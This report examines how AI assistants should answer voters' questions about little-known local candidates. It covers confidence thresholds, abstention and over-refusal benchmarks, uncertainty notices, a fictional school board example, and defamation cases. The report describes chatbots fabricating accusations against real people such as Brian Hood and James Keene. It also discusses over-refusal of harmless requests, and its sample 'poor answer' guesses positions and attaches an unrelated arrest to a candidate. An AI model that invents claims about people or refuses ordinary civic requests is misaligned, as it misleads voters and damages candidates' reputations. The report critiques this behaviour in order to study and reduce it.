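The remaining policy is to judge each claim separately. If a voter asks about a school board candidate, the assistant might confirm from the county's list that she is running, report the occupation printed on the ballot, and decline to state her position on the bond measure because it found no record of one. This gives the voter the known facts and avoids guesses that could misrepresent the candidate.

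This requires a rule for how sure is sure enough. Kalai and colleagues proposed one in their 2025 paper on why models hallucinate. The test-giver picks a confidence threshold, t, and tells the model to answer only if its confidence is higher than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

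p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model gets the highest score by following the instruction. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, which is the same as setting t to zero. A guess then never scores lower than a blank, so always guessing gets the best results.

Suppose a model is 60 percent confident that a candidate is a nurse. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so it should answer.

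| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |
| 99% | 99 | −39.0 |

Choosing a threshold for answering means judging how much harm a wrong answer would do. If a right answer does b units of good and a wrong one does c units of harm, answering is worthwhile when p, the probability of being right, is greater than c/(b + c). The one-point penalty in Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test implies a threshold of 50 percent, which is sensible for comparing models on general knowledge. But a developer who used the same scoring to train a model on questions about real people would teach it to say that someone had committed a crime when it was only 51 percent sure.

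### An occupation, a position and a crime

For an occupation, a confidence threshold of about 75 percent seems reasonable, because calling an accountant a bookkeeper does little harm and a correct answer is useful to the voter. An assistant can often be much more confident in a slightly different claim. It may be only 60 percent sure that a candidate works as a nurse but 99 percent sure that the ballot describes her as one, and the second statement is nearly as useful.

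A policy position needs a higher threshold, perhaps 90 percent, because a voter may choose a candidate on that point alone. Positions are also easy to guess. A model might infer from a candidate's party that she opposes a school bond and be right 75 percent of the time. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 × 9 = −1.5. Even a correct guess adds little, since a voter who knows the candidate's party could make the same inference. If the assistant knows only the candidate's party, it can state that and leave the inference to the voter.

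An assistant should be about 99 percent sure before it says that a candidate committed a crime. A false accusation can end a campaign, and the candidate never agreed to that risk. The assistant also has to be right both that the crime happened and that this candidate committed it. If it is 95 percent sure of each and the two are independent, it is only about 90 percent sure of both.

Such a high threshold could suppress a true conviction that is the most important fact about a candidate, such as embezzlement of public money by someone running for county treasurer. The formula can account for this by giving more points for reporting a true conviction. If a true report earns 10 points and a false one loses 200, the threshold falls to 200/210, or about 95 percent. But even a 99 percent threshold will rarely suppress a conviction like this one, because a court file or a careful news report will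 usually identify the person by age, address or former job. It will mostly suppress accusations that rest on a matching name or an anonymous post.

The stakes are higher still when a model repeats an error. If a thousand voters ask about the same candidate and the model is 60 percent confident in its answer, it may well give nearly all of them that answer, and if it is wrong, nearly all of them will be misinformed. In a school board race decided by thirty votes, that is a reason to require more confidence before answering than one would for a single conversation.

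A request to match candidates to a voter's views also calls for higher confidence thresholds. If five positions each have an independent 90 percent chance of being right, there is only a 59 percent chance that all five are right.

### When a model is wrong about how sure it is

The threshold rule works only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 90 percent confident in its answers about obscure people but right only half the time, those answers will pass a 75 percent threshold. Its confidence implies an average score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 per answer, but the actual average is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.0, which is worse than declining to answer.

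This objection is serious for local candidates, because a familiar name can be enough to make a model answer, and post-training can make its confidence less reliable. Developers can correct for overconfidence by testing a model on people whose details they have checked and lowering its stated confidence to match its accuracy. But the correction will be too small if the people in the test are better documented than the candidates voters ask about.

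If the model gives different answers when asked the same question several times, it should decline to answer. Matching answers may still be wrong, because the model repeats many of its errors.

When asked about a little-known candidate, an assistant should leave out any specific claim it can't trace to a source, even if it is confident that it remembers the claim correctly. This will probably prevent few correct answers. Assistants also seem able to follow this rule. In the test with German and Dutch voting guides, GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time the relevant passage was missing.

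When the assistant has a source, it can rely less on its own confidence and check the page for the candidate's town and office, the date, and whether the author is the candidate, an opponent or a reporter. A model can get these wrong too, as one did when it read vague positions into vague passages. But the voter can open the page and see the mistake, which isn't possible when the assistant answers from memory.

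### How well models abstain

The broadest test of abstention, *AbstentionBench* (2025) by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets. Many of the questions were impossible to answer properly because they had no known answer, left out necessary details, contained a false assumption or depended on outdated information.

Questions about local candidates can have any of these faults. "Why did she vote to close the library?" contains a false assumption if the candidate has never held office. "Is Maria Garcia a good choice?" leaves out necessary details if the county has three people with that name. A question about an incumbent's opponent may be about the previous election.

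Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason step by step, which usually improves their answers in mathematics, made them 24 percent worse at abstaining on average. A carefully written instruction helped, but it didn't make up for the models' inability to reason about gaps in their information. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and some current ones decline far more readily when they lack a fact. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that is better at solving problems will also be better at identifying problems that have no solution.

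Research on over-refusal covers the opposite mistake, declining a request the model should have met. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) assembled 80,000 harmless requests that looked harmful. Models that rejected more harmful requests generally also rejected more of the harmless ones. Those requests concerned safety rather than missing knowledge, but a developer who tries to stop an assistant from inventing biographies could easily cause the same problem. The assistant might refuse to name the candidates on the county's own list.

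Developers have run similar tests on elections. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 600 prompts, half of them legitimate, such as requests for help with campaign material, and half harmful, such as attempts to create misinformation. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent. These results are excellent, but they measure whether Claude follows Anthropic's usage policy. They don't measure whether it declines to invent a résumé, because a voter who asks about a candidate's career is making a legitimate request.

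In another Anthropic test, with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95 percent, so they answered 8 and 5 percent of the prompts without searching. Skipping the search matters a great deal when the question is about a first-time candidate, though it matters little when the question is about the length of a senator's term.

A useful test for local races would measure both how often an assistant wrongly declines to answer and how often it answers when it shouldn't. Researchers would list the facts that good sources establish about each candidate, along with plausible questions that no source answers. They would then report how many of the facts the assistant gave and how many of the questions it left open. An assistant that blocked or answered everything would fail one of these measures.

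### What the developers' own rules say

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published relevant rules, which are clearer about political neutrality than about what to do when evidence is missing.

Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant and convey no more or less confidence than it has. The constitution also treats needless refusal as a real drawback rather than a safe default. Together, these principles imply that Claude should decide claim by claim whether to answer, but they set no numerical threshold.

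An assistant should apply the same standard of evidence to both candidates, even if one description ends up shorter. Anthropic trains Claude to give different political viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor," and a model scores poorly in Anthropic's tests if it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. This is a good standard for arguments about taxes, but it could do harm if a model applied it to candidates. If an incumbent has twelve years of recorded votes and her challenger has only a filing form, the model would have to cut the incumbent's record or pad the challenger's to describe both at equal length.

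OpenAI sets out its rules in a document called the Model Spec. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) cites its principle that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control, and should not conceal relevant facts to nudge anyone. Since its first version, in May 2024, the Model Spec has also ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

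Like the threshold rule, that ranking places no answer above a wrong answer. But a ranking isn't enough to determine whether a model should answer at 60 percent confidence, because that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The difference may be small for a candidate's occupation, but it is enormous for an alleged crime.

Google's *We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world* describes AI features that are "reliable, neutral, and offer a range of perspectives when asked for an opinion." It mainly emphasizes official information such as voting requirements, key dates and results. For a school board race, an official source can confirm who is running, but there may be no range of perspectives on a candidate whom nobody has written about.

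Rules on private individuals do not fit local candidates well. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. The spec distinguishes a public official's office telephone number from a personal one. Anthropic's constitution lists individual privacy among the values Claude should weigh. A person who runs for the water board has made her qualifications and views a public matter, but not her children's school or her medical history. In many places, the filing form includes her home address, which an assistant may need to tell her apart from someone with the same name. It can use the address for that purpose without repeating it to everyone who asks about her.

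## How should an assistant tell a voter what is missing?

When an assistant can answer only part of a question, it should name the missing part beside the answer it affects and say where it looked. Chatbots more often add a general disclaimer that the whole answer may contain mistakes.

Most of the evidence on how readers respond to warnings and expressions of doubt comes from experiments with medical questions, logic problems, puzzles and national political issues. None of these experiments included questions about candidates, so they are only indirect evidence of how voters would respond in a school board race.

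### The general disclaimer

In Schaul and Duncan's Washington Post test of AI voter guides, chatbots typically warned that the guide could be wrong or sent voters to a state lookup tool, but this advice often came below hundreds of words of partly incorrect detail. Jevin West, a University of Washington researcher, told them that disclaimers have limited effect because voters don't go to official sources to check. He was more hopeful about the separate link to a trusted partner's website that ChatGPT and Claude add below many election answers.

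For a similar reason, AlgorithmWatch rejects generic advice to check answers. If a warning appears under every answer, voters can't use it to tell which ones to doubt.

Disclaimers can still do some good. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gave 400 Americans logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of objects in photographs. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For about a quarter of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

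On the logic questions, people who saw no reminder followed good advice 66 percent of the time and bad advice 56 percent of the time when it contradicted their first answer. With the reminder, those rates were 71 and 44 percent. The reminder had no clear benefit on the estimation task, and it didn't significantly improve final accuracy on either task. Participants saw it at most four times, and the researchers warn that people who see the same message constantly, as regular users of an assistant would, may learn to ignore it.

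*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of such research, treats this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. That seems a little harsh, because the reminder did change behavior on the logic questions.

A warning had a larger effect in two experiments on political persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss a political issue with a model instructed to change their minds. Without a warning, participants moved an average of 8.4 points toward the model's side on a 100-point scale. First reading a short warning that models can have motives and present information selectively reduced this shift by about 48 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Telling people which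 side the model would take made no detectable difference.

It probably helped that these participants read the warning before the conversation rather than after it, and that the warning described a specific danger. But Orchinik and Rand measured persuasion, not whether people noticed false claims. A voter who resists a chatbot's arguments about housing may still believe its false claim that a candidate is a nurse.

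The evidence on a disclaimer's position alone is weak. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages with a disclaimer at the top, in bold at the end, in ordinary type at the end, or nowhere. They rated the disclaimer's influence between 3.23 and 3.40 on a five-point scale in the three positions, and the differences weren't statistically significant. They also gave a 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings can't have measured its influence very well. More usefully, one participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased that person's confidence in it.

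### Percentages, hedges and highlighted words

Developers could replace the general disclaimer with a signal of how sure the assistant is about each answer. The largest recent test suggests that readers respond only slightly to such signals. Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some of the answers were wrong, and most came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or a sentence about how far sources agreed.

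Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those marked as low confidence. Ratings of correct and incorrect answers differed by almost exactly the same amount, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. Once participants learned that an answer was wrong, their trust in the chatbot fell by an average of 1.4 points, and it fell further if the answer had been marked as high confidence.

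Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One, who thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." If an assistant put "85% confident" beside a candidate's biography, some voters would take it as a reason not to check it themselves.

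More detailed signals of uncertainty can also discourage checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. When the interface highlighted the words the model was least sure of, people agreed with the AI 73 percent of the time, up from 67 percent without any signal. When it showed the uncertainty of each step in the reasoning, they clicked a link on 32 percent of questions instead of 56 percent and searched the web less. None of the signals made their final answers more accurate.

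Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. However, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that the meaning of "probably" and "I think" depends heavily on context, and that models' use of such phrases often doesn't match their internal confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between a model's confidence and the confidence readers think it has.

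Hedges work much better when they appear only on the wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place. Most participants couldn't see the board, so they had to judge from the AI's message whether it had picked the right piece.

| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
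|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, with a hedge on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with a hedge when the model's own uncertainty was high | 50% | 60% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Describing the piece helped because they could compare the description with what they had asked for. An assistant can similarly write about a candidate, "her ballot filing lists her as a nurse" instead of "she works in health care."

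The hedges in the third row worked so well because the researchers knew which moves were wrong, information an assistant doesn't have. When Poelitz and colleagues used the model's own uncertainty to place the hedges, people rejected many correct moves and still accepted half of the wrong ones. Each group had only 42 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the result is a good reason not to base a notice on the model's confidence alone.

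An assistant can instead report facts about its search. For example, it can say that the newest page it found about a candidate is from March. That date doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and a voter will understand it.

### What to put in a coverage notice

A coverage notice is a short statement of what the assistant's sources contain and what they leave out. A useful one has five parts.

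| Part | Example | What the voter can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant searched | "I searched the county election site and the local newspaper." | Look somewhere else |
| The date of the newest source | "The newest page I found about her is from March." | Consider whether things have changed |
| Who wrote it | "This comes from her own campaign page." | Treat it as her account of herself |
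| Which questions remain open | "I found no statement from her about the bond." | Ask her, or decide without it |
| Where the official answer is | A link to the county's candidate list | Confirm who is running |

The account of the search should come from the software's log of queries and pages, because a model that writes it from memory could invent it too. It should also list pages the assistant could not open. While Ballotpedia was blocking ChatGPT, voters who saw a line such as "I could not open Ballotpedia" would have known to check the profiles there themselves.

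The assistant should date each candidate's information separately. If the incumbent's latest vote was last week and the challenger's page is two years old, a single date for the whole answer would make the old page look current. The date should be when somebody last updated the page, not when the assistant read it. Outdated answers are common enough to justify the extra words. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 20 percent of DeepSeek's English answers to their voting questions gave outdated information.

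They also found that omissions were more common than errors. Across all six models, 16 percent of the English answers were incomplete or unclear, while 6 percent were outdated and 6 percent were inaccurate in other ways. An answer counted as incomplete if its main point was correct but a voter who followed it could still run into trouble, for example by missing a required step. These questions were about how to vote, and official sources had the missing details. For a local candidate, the missing detail may not be online at all, so it is more important to point out the gap.

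Assistants often leave users to notice gaps. *EJAI* (2026), a study of a civic AI system for questions about data centers and environmental justice, distinguishes gaps that the AI points out from gaps that users have to infer, such as when it answers with general information instead. An assistant leaves the second kind of gap if a voter asks about a candidate's view on a bond and it describes her party's view on taxes. A voter reading quickly may not notice the substitution.

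*AgentHabit* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle everyday tasks, lists five ways an agent can respond to missing information. It can ask for the information and wait, ask while continuing, continue with a stated assumption, continue with an unstated one, or drop that part of the task without explanation. The right choice depends on who has the information. If the assistant doesn't know the voter's address, it should ask before listing any races. If it doesn't know a candidate's position, asking the voter won't help, so it should say that it doesn't know and continue with the rest of the answer.

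Long answers need notices in more than one place. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that people who see that parts of a long answer are uncertain still have to work out which parts matter and what to do about them. In a guide to thirty races, a notice at the end is too far from the claims it concerns. The assistant could put one line about its search at the top and mark each gap beside the candidate it affects. It should mark only the gaps that are relevant to the voter's question, or the notices will be as easy to ignore as the general disclaimer.

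The link to the official answer should also stand out. States United found that ChatGPT, which usually sends voters to a state election site when they ask about polling places, mentioned one in only 34 percent of its other answers. A bare list of links isn't enough. When Google replaced its summaries with links, its responses averaged nearly ten links and only nine words of text, so voters had to guess which link was the official one.

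A model also has to detect that information is missing before it can report the gap. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a method for judging whether a text contains enough information to answer a question. The method was right 68 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the set of questions, and usually did better than the two methods it was compared with. If an assistant that is right 80 percent of the time makes this judgment for three candidates on five questions, it will get about three of the 15 judgments wrong. Sometimes it will report a gap that its sources fill, and sometimes it will treat a vague slogan as an answer. Newer models may well do better, but voters still need the links to catch these mistakes.

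A notice that lists six searches could make an answer seem well researched, even if all six found nothing useful. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said links made it seem that the AI had done research, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support. The assistant should therefore say what it failed to find before listing where it looked.

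### "I found nothing" and "she has no position"

If an assistant searches for a candidate's statement about a school bond and finds none, it should write "I found nothing" rather than "nothing exists" or "she has no position," because an unsuccessful search supports only the first claim.

An assistant can almost never support the claim that "nothing exists," because it covers every forum, flyer, Facebook group and newspaper archive in the county, including those a search engine can't read. The Ballot Brief made this mistake about the campaign websites of some members of Congress.

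If an assistant says a candidate has no position on a bond measure, it is making a claim about what she thinks, and that can hurt her. Voters may conclude that she hasn't bothered to read the measure, when she may have explained her view while campaigning door to door. The assistant should say she has no position only if she has said that she is undecided. If a civic group reports that she didn't return its questionnaire, the assistant can repeat that and name the group, but she may still have a view.

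How much an unsuccessful search reveals depends on how much the candidate has published. Suppose 80 percent of candidates have a view on the bond. If an incumbent has one, a search will find it 95 percent of the time, because she has voted on the matter and reporters have asked her about it. If a newcomer has one, a search will find it only 20 percent of the time. The chance that a candidate has a view even though the search found nothing is then

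- for the incumbent, (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) = 17 percent
- for the newcomer, (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2) = 76 percent

Only the incumbent's silence is therefore informative, since the chance that the newcomer has a view has barely changed from 80 percent. If the assistant writes "no statement found" for both, many voters will interpret the two silences the same way. It can prevent this by adding that the newcomer has never held office and that the search found only one page about him.

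### When one candidate has a longer record

When an incumbent has hundreds of recorded votes and her opponent has one web page, an accurate answer will usually contain much more about the incumbent.

A long entry can hurt a candidate. Every vote an incumbent has cast in office can lose them some support, whereas a voter can imagine that a newcomer with a blank entry agrees with them about everything. But a short entry can also make a candidate look unprepared or not serious, when it is short because no reporter covered the race. It is unclear which effect is stronger in a local race, and it probably varies with how popular the incumbent is.

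Giving every candidate the same number of words can mislead voters, even though it looks fair. The assistant would have to pad the newcomer's entry or cut the incumbent's. It might pad by inventing material, such as expanding "I will listen to parents" into a paragraph about his collaborative approach to governance, or adding positions typical of his party. Cutting the incumbent's entry to two sentences would avoid invention, but it would hide votes that the public has a right to judge.

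An assistant should start from the official list of candidates and name everyone on it, even if all it can add to a name is "I found only the candidate's filing." Describing only the candidates with enough material would hide the others completely.

The best option is to use the same headings for every candidate and show where information is missing. The assistant should choose the headings from the voter's question before it searches. If it chooses them afterward, it will tend to pick the topics on which the incumbent has the most to show, and her opponents will have blanks under all of them. A heading such as "votes on the board" doesn't apply to someone who has never served, so that candidate's entry should read "does not apply" instead of "none found."

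Treating candidates equally means asking the same questions about each one, searching equally hard for answers and applying the same standard of evidence. The assistant should search for each name separately and try the same kinds of sources, because a single search for the race may return ten pages about the incumbent and none about anyone else. If it writes more about one candidate than another, it should explain why in one sentence, such as "There is more here about the incumbent because she has eight years of recorded votes."

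### Matching candidates to a voter's values

Missing information matters even more when a voter asks which candidate is the best match. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat, had 61 candidates for governor and many lesser-known races on his June primary ballot. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he uploaded the ballot, asked Claude which candidates shared his values and finished in under half an hour. He called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done."

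An assistant that recommends a candidate has to decide how to treat unknown positions, and that choice can change which candidate it recommends. Suppose a voter names five issues. The incumbent agrees with the voter on three and disagrees on two. The newcomer's web page covers only one of the five, and he agrees with the voter on it. If the assistant counts unknown positions as disagreements, the incumbent scores 60 percent and the newcomer 20. If it ignores them, the newcomer scores 100 percent and the incumbent still scores 60.

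Both scores are misleading, because the newcomer might agree with the voter on anything from one issue to all five. The assistant should report that the incumbent agrees on three issues and disagrees on two, and that the newcomer agrees on one and has no known position on four. It should rank them only if the unknown positions couldn't change the order. For example, if the incumbent disagreed with the voter on all five issues, the newcomer would be the closer match whatever he thought about the other four.

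Some voters will want a name anyway. The assistant could then answer that the incumbent is the closest match among the candidates whose positions it could find, and list the candidates it couldn't compare. This still favors candidates who publish a lot, but at least the voter knows it. The assistant could also suggest one question to send to the candidates on that list, about the issue the voter cares about most.

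### A fictional school board race

Suppose a voter in the invented town of Larkmoor uses an assistant to find out who is running for a school board seat and what the candidates think about a $40 million bond and a plan to close Eastfield Elementary.

Carol Whitfield has been on the board since 2018. Its minutes show that she voted to put the bond on the ballot and voted against closing Eastfield. Neil Drummond has a campaign page, where he promises to "get every tax dollar into the classroom" and mentions neither issue. Paul Mercer has only a candidate filing, which gives his address and his occupation, electrician. Police in another state arrested a different Paul Mercer for fraud in 2023, and that story is the top search result for the name.

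A poor answer might look like this:

> Carol Whitfield is the experienced choice. She strongly supports the $40 million bond and has fought to keep Eastfield open. Neil Drummond, a local businessman, would bring fresh energy. He opposes the bond as wasteful and would likely close Eastfield to save money. Paul Mercer, an electrician, has not taken a position on either issue. Voters should also know about his 2023 arrest for fraud.
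>
> AI can make mistakes. Please verify important information.

A good answer could begin with one sentence and a table:

> The county's list of October 2 has three candidates for this seat, shown here in ballot order.

| | Neil Drummond | Paul Mercer | Carol Whitfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation on the ballot | Business owner | Electrician | School board member |
| School bond | No statement found | No statement found | Voted to put it on the ballot (minutes, March 12) |
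| Closing Eastfield | No statement found | No statement found | Voted against it (minutes, June 11) |
| Newest source | His campaign page, updated September 3 | His candidate filing, August 7 | Board minutes, October 8 |

> I found no statement from Drummond or Mercer on either issue, but they may have made one somewhere I couldn't search. Drummond's page includes a promise to "get every tax dollar into the classroom" but doesn't mention the bond. There is more about Whitfield because she has been on the board since 2018. On October 20, I searched the county and school district sites, the local newspaper and the web for each name. I left out results for "Paul Mercer" that I couldn't connect to this candidate. The county's list is the official record of who is running. Drummond's page has an email address, and the county election office may be able to tell you how to contact Mercer.

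The poor answer infers from Drummond's slogan that he opposes the bond, then guesses his view on Eastfield from that. But he might support the bond because it pays for classrooms. The good answer quotes the slogan so the voter can see how little it reveals.

The poor answer also claims too much about Whitfield, whose record is the best of the three. A board member who has doubts about a bond can still vote to put it on the ballot because she thinks voters should decide. The good answer reports her vote and its date and leaves out "experienced choice" and "fresh energy," which are judgments the voter didn't ask for.

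For Mercer, the assistant replaces "has not taken a position" with "no statement found." It also leaves out the arrest because only the name connects it to him, which is far too little evidence for such a serious claim. The assistant doesn't have to prove first that the two men are different people.

Deciding whether to mention the unrelated results at all is harder. Mentioning them could lead a voter to search for Mercer, and the arrest would come up first. But many voters will search for him anyway, and the mention warns them that a story under his name may be about someone else. The good answer therefore mentions the results without describing the crime. If the voter asks directly about the arrest, the assistant should say it found no evidence that the story is about the candidate.

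The poor answer is easier to use because it gives a voter who opposes the bond a candidate to support, but Drummond may not oppose it. The good answer leaves that voter undecided, but they have an email address they can write to and two weeks to do so.

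## What is owed to a candidate who is described falsely?

An AI company owes a candidate a quick way to report a false statement and a correction that takes effect before people vote. Courts are too slow to provide a correction in time, and complaints to the companies have often failed, even when lawyers sent them.

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was the only local officeholder among those who complained about false answers in the cases below. The others include a radio host, an activist and a solar company. Most local candidates have less money than these complainants had, and much less time.

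### Why an obscure candidate suffers more

A voter who has read nothing else about a school board candidate has little reason to doubt an invented bribery charge against her.

A candidate may never learn that an AI assistant has described her falsely. She can read a false newspaper story the morning it appears and call the editor, but an assistant answers each voter in private and may answer differently when she checks. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, had a concert canceled after its organizers read online that he had convictions for sexual offenses. A Google AI summary had confused him with someone else, according to The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026). A canceled concert prompts questions, but a voter who turns against a candidate has no reason to tell her.

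A few misinformed voters can decide a small race. Pew's figures suggest that about one American adult in twenty used a chatbot to look into a candidate's background. At that rate, a school board race with 5,000 voters would include about 250 of these people. If an assistant repeats a false accusation against a candidate and 16 of them switch their votes to her opponent, a win by 30 votes becomes a loss by 2. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and the secret ballot would make it very hard to show.

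Corrections also lose value quickly. Many Americans vote by mail weeks before election day, so a correction on the final weekend comes too late for anyone who has already returned a ballot.

### The whistleblower ChatGPT called a criminal

Brian Hood once worked for a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, where he helped expose bribes paid to win contracts for printing banknotes. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne. ChatGPT was describing him as one of the culprits in the bribery he had reported (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2024). *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he heard about it from constituents.

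Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a letter demanding a retraction. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Australian law required him to wait 28 days for a response before suing. Hood didn't think a disclaimer excused the answer, because he saw "a massive difference" between warning of a few mistakes and inventing something so harmful.

Brian Hood never sued. The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant* quotes him as saying that "cost was a huge factor," because the case would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. Many local candidates spend less than that on their whole campaign.

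OpenAI eventually stopped ChatGPT from making the accusation, but in a way that would badly harm a candidate. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood," probably because of his complaint. The block also prevented ChatGPT from explaining that he had exposed the bribery, and it affected everyone else with the same name.

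James Keene, an American author, alleges a similar reversal. The FBI sent him into a prison to befriend a suspected serial killer, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatized the story. According to his lawsuit, Google's AI Overviews said that Keene was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In both cases, the man's name appears in many texts about a crime, and the model seems to have confused his role in it. The same could happen to a former town clerk who reported missing money and then ran for office.

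### What a candidate must prove in an American court

Libel is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, as the law professor Eugene Volokh put it in a Lawfare interview. In July 2026, a Delaware judge set out the elements in more detail. Under the state's law, wrote Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a plaintiff has to show five things:

1. The statement was defamatory.
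2. It reached someone other than the plaintiff.
3. It was about the plaintiff.
4. The person who received it would understand it as defamatory.
5. It caused an injury.

Many errors that hurt candidates don't meet the first requirement. If an assistant says a candidate has withdrawn, she may lose more votes than she would to an invented scandal, but withdrawing from a race isn't disgraceful. The same is true if the assistant omits her or gives her the wrong position on a school bond.

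In July 2026, Google's AI Overview showed a false claim that Anna Mae's, a bakery in Ontario, was about to close. The bakery had been mixed up with one of the same name in Illinois. The owner started an online campaign to dispel the rumor, according to PPC Land's *Google AI Overview forces Anna Mae's Bakery to deny fake July 31* (2026). A candidate could do the same, but she would probably reach few of the voters who had seen the error.

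AI companies probably can't rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, because no user wrote the false sentence. In a discussion published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Volokh explains that the law doesn't cover text a company's own AI generates.

Fault is the hardest thing for a candidate to prove. A private person generally has to show only that the publisher was careless, but a public figure has to prove "actual malice" by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It does not require hatred of the plaintiff.

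The actual malice standard covers minor candidates, at least for accusations that bear on their fitness for office. The US Supreme Court applied it in 1971 in *Ocala Star-Banner Co. v. Damron*, which involved an error much like a chatbot confusing two people with similar names. Leonard Damron was mayor of a small Florida town and a candidate for county tax assessor. The local newspaper reported that he faced a perjury charge, but the charge was against his brother James. An editor who had run stories about Leonard and had never heard of James had changed the name. Leonard lost the election two weeks later. A jury awarded him damages, but the Supreme Court threw out the verdict because the jury had not applied the actual malice standard.

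An AI company's legal position is even stronger than the newspaper's. The candidate has to show that the people responsible for the publication had the guilty state of mind, and possibly no employee saw the sentence before a voter did. Until somebody tells the company about an error, the candidate has almost no way to prove this.

### Disclaimers in court

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The journalist suspected an error and confirmed it within 90 minutes. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

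In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman (2025) reports that Walters lost on three grounds. The court found that a reasonable user in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and that he was owed no damages. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual harm. In *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, Tedone (2026) considers the outcome hard to dispute on those facts.

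The facts would be different for most voters. The journalist knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and he sat on the board of the foundation whose money Walters had supposedly embezzled. A voter who asks about a library board candidate may know nothing that would expose an error. The court also gave weight to ChatGPT's warnings. Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, this kind of lawsuit is pointless.

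Later courts have been less willing to accept that defense. In January 2026, Google argued in Keene's case that its disclaimers meant ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews conveyed facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). In September, the judge let part of the case proceed, partly because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. In Starbuck's case, Adams also declined to rule on the disclaimers without evidence of what users saw.

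A court in Munich held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle reported that the court found the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and pay 80 percent of the legal costs. Google is appealing, according to *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026).

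The Munich court's view of readers fits the experimental evidence better, because many people follow an AI's bad advice even right after being reminded to check it.

### The cases still open

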